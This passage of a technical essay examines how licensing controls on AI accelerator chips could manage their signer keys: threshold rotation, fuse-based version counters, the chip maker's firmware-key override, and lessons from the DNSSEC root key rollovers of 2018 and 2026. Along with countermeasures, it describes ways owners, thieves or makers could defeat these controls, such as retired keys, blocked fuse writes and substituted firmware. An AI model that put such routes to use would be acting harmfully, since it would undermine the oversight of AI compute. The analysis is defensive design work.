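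The Update Framework has a rule for replacing its root file, the equivalent of a signer table. Enough holders of the old keys must sign the new file, and so must enough holders of the new keys. Applied to a chip that has version 7 of its signer table and receives version 8, the procedure would be:

1. Check that the new version number is exactly one higher than the current one.
2. Count the valid signatures using the keys and threshold in version 7.
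3. Count them again using the keys and threshold in version 8.
4. Save the new table, then raise the version counter, then start using the table.

Checking signatures against the old table prevents outsiders from appointing themselves. The chip also checks them against the new table, to avoid adopting one with too few working keys to authorize it, such as a table where a typing error has made three of the five keys unusable. If F replaces C, signatures from A, B and D pass both checks, because those three are in both tables. This leaves F's key untested, so a careful designer would also require a signature from every new authorizer. Replacing all five authorizers at once takes at least six signatures, because nobody is in both tables.

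In the fourth step, the chip has to save the new table before raising its counter. If it raised the counter first and then lost power, it would reject its only saved table as out of date and could never run again.

A chip that has been in a warehouse since version 7 of the signer table can't update directly to version 10, because the two versions may have no signers in common. It has to install versions 8 and 9 first, so retired keys still work on chips that haven't updated. Someone who buys three retired keys from version 7 can sign a false version 8 for any chip that still has the version 7 table. A device with an internet connection could look for the genuine version 8, but an offline chip receives only what its owner provides. Authorizers should therefore destroy retired keys.

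### One-way memory and permanent keys

The version counter has to be stored in memory where an owner can't turn it back. The one-way fuses that record used licenses would work, and so would the fuses used for the firmware ratchet, a counter that sets the oldest firmware version a chip will run. New tables are issued much less often than licenses, so ten fuses could last a decade at one table a year.

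The chip can keep the signed table in ordinary flash memory and only the version number in fuses. Storing the whole table in fuses would use too many of them, because a single Ed25519 public key has 256 bits. If an owner overwrote the flash with version 7 after the chip's counter had reached 8, the chip would reject the table.

The owner might still be able to stop the counter from changing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that writing to antifuses, another kind of one-way memory, requires an external high-voltage source that an attacker might disable. The chip should therefore read the counter back and use the new table only after the number has changed.

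The same proposal avoids these problems for its thousands of security blocks by hardwiring the public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes as it makes the circuit. If keys were instead written into antifuses after manufacturing, someone could write the wrong ones, by accident or on purpose. But if the ROM lists separate keys for A to E, C keeps its vote on every existing chip until the chip is scrapped. Joint signing has its clearest advantage here, because the authorizers can replace C by resharing, without changing the circuit. If the joint private key leaks, however, thieves can license every chip with the matching public key for the rest of the chip's life.

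A designer could reduce that danger by putting spare public keys in the ROM, along with one-way bits that disable each key when the authorizers retire it. Chip makers already use a similar method for firmware, and Petrie quotes an Nvidia description of the H100 that mentions "key revocation". The authorizers would have to create the spare keys before the factory made the chips and keep them safe, unused, for years. The chip should also block any attempt to disable its last key, or a thief could forge a series of revocations and shut it down permanently.

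### The firmware signing key

All these precautions assume that the chip's firmware applies them. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the only thing that protects it from modification is the chip maker's signature. A maker that alone controls the firmware signing key can therefore replace any signer table:

1. It writes firmware with a new table, for example one that lists only its own key and has a threshold of one.
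2. It gives this firmware a higher version number and signs it.
3. A chip owner installs it. The chip checks the maker's signature and the version number, finds both valid, and starts the new firmware.
4. The chip now accepts licenses from the maker alone.

A chip maker can use its firmware key to override the license rule without signatures from A to E, whether they use FROST, a signature list or a reconstructed key. Petrie advises against letting chip makers decide who gets licenses, since they might hesitate to refuse a customer, but the firmware key gives them that power. Anyone who steals the key has the same power, as does an employee who slips in a backdoor or a government that can give the company orders. If five states negotiate a 3-of-5 rule, the state where the chip maker is based might therefore be able to override it.

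This power works better for freeing chips than for stopping them, because owners who want to escape licensing will install the altered firmware, while owners who would lose access can refuse it. The maker could still hide a stricter table in an update that owners need for other reasons.

One partial remedy is for the chip maker to split its signing key among several of its staff, who would sign firmware with FROST. A thief or a corrupt employee would then need accomplices. Splitting the key doesn't restrain the company itself or a government that can compel it.

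A stronger one is to make chips reject firmware unless the authorizers approve it too, as the rule-enforcing processor proposed by Petrie and Aarne does. The maker's signature would show that the firmware will run properly on the chip, and the authorizers' signatures would show that they accept what it does. For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

- **The check must be somewhere the maker can't change alone.** If ordinary firmware counts the approvals, the maker can sign a version that doesn't. The code has to be in the boot ROM, which means that adding it to chips already sold through a firmware update would not bind the maker.
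- **The approvers must be replaceable.** Keys fixed in the boot ROM create the same problem as keys fixed in a security block. The ROM could contain one joint public key whose shares the authorizers can move, or it could read a signed table from flash and its version from fuses.
- **Approvers must know what they are approving.** Each needs to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the file they sign. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the system to be open source and auditable.
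- **The strictest rule must cover all firmware.** Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change the rules for later updates. A chip can't tell by looking at new firmware whether it does this. If three authorizers can approve a supposed bug fix but changing the rules takes four, three of them could change the rules by calling it a bug fix.

Approval also takes time. When researchers find a flaw in released firmware, attackers can exploit it until enough authorizers have reviewed the correction, and three of five authorizers could block the correction altogether. A separate processor for licensing would help, because the chip maker could then update the rest of the chip without the authorizers' approval. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make components for each AI accelerator, so the processor could come from a different company. But if that company alone signed the processor's firmware,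 it would take over the chip maker's power.

Hardwiring the license check takes it out of firmware, so nobody can change it later, for good or bad reasons. But the chip maker still designs the circuits, and it or the factory could add a backdoor. To catch this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design.

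### The DNSSEC root key rollovers

ICANN has replaced the DNSSEC root key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026, which provides evidence of what happens when a public key built into millions of devices changes. Each replacement, called a rollover, affected resolvers, the servers and programs that look up internet addresses for users. A resolver needs a copy of the root's public key to check DNSSEC signatures.

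Many DNS resolvers can learn a new root key automatically. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, they trust a new key after seeing it in the root zone for a time, signed by the current key. The 30-day wait keeps a thief who has the current key from installing another one immediately. A similar delay for chips would give the authorizers time to object to a false signer table. But an offline chip would need a trustworthy clock to measure the delay, and its owner could keep the objection from reaching it.

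ICANN had planned the first rollover of the root key for October 2017. A new feature let resolvers report which root keys they trusted, and two weeks before the date, about 8 percent of those reporting still trusted only the old one. ICANN postponed the change for a year. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) traced many of the later reports of only the old key to a single VPN software provider, whose apps included a file with only that key. The provider released corrected versions, and the number of such reports fell sharply.

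The rollover on October 11, 2018, went well for most users. Müller and colleagues monitored 35,719 resolvers and found 359 that probably had problems because of the new key. Operators fixed 218 of them within an hour, and only three were still failing at the end of the observation period. The new key very likely caused an outage at EIR, an Irish internet provider.

After ICANN marked the old key as revoked in January 2019, some outdated resolvers began requesting the root's keys over and over. At two of the thirteen root servers, these requests rose from 15 million a day before the rollover to more than a billion in March. One source was a class exercise that a university had left running on virtual machines. By the end of July 2019, almost 39 percent of reporting resolvers again listed the old key among their trusted keys, at least partly because new installations of popular software still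 included it. A chip maker could cause the same problem with a factory-reset image that contains an old signer table, unless the chip's version counter rejects it.

For the second rollover, IANA published the new key on its website in July 2024 and added it to the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before the change. The algorithm stayed the same (APNIC, 2026). ICANN said that more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key by July 2026, but still told administrators to check that the automatic update had worked.

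The root switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was evaluating reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN expects to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, the stage when the flood of requests began last time.

The known failures were small. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, examined a year-old ASUS router whose latest official firmware, released on August 31, 2026, trusted only the old key. The router rejected genuine answers for the addresses that hosted Reddit's images, so the site's main page loaded without them. Volunteers who maintain alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*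 also mentions an administrator's report that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered.

Chip authorizers would have some advantages over ICANN. They would know which chips they license and could require each one to report its signer table before it gets another license. ICANN had to infer the state of the world's resolvers from the few that sent reports, and it couldn't tell how many people depended on each resolver.

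In other ways their task is harder. An administrator whose resolver fails can turn off signature checking or switch to another resolver, but the owner of a licensed chip isn't supposed to have a way around the check. Missing a small share of devices also matters more. In August 2019, about 1 percent of reporting resolvers still had only the old key. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design meant to keep attackers from unlocking that many. ICANN also chose its dates years ahead, while the old key was still safe. But if someone steals three authorizers' keys, they can immediately forge licenses for every chip that hasn't received a new table.

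Practicing replacements while nothing is wrong would help. ICANN intends to replace the root key every three years from now on (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). According to Domain Brief, the next rollover will also change the algorithm, introducing a new ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029. Authorizers who replaced a signer table every year would similarly learn, before an emergency, which chips can't update.
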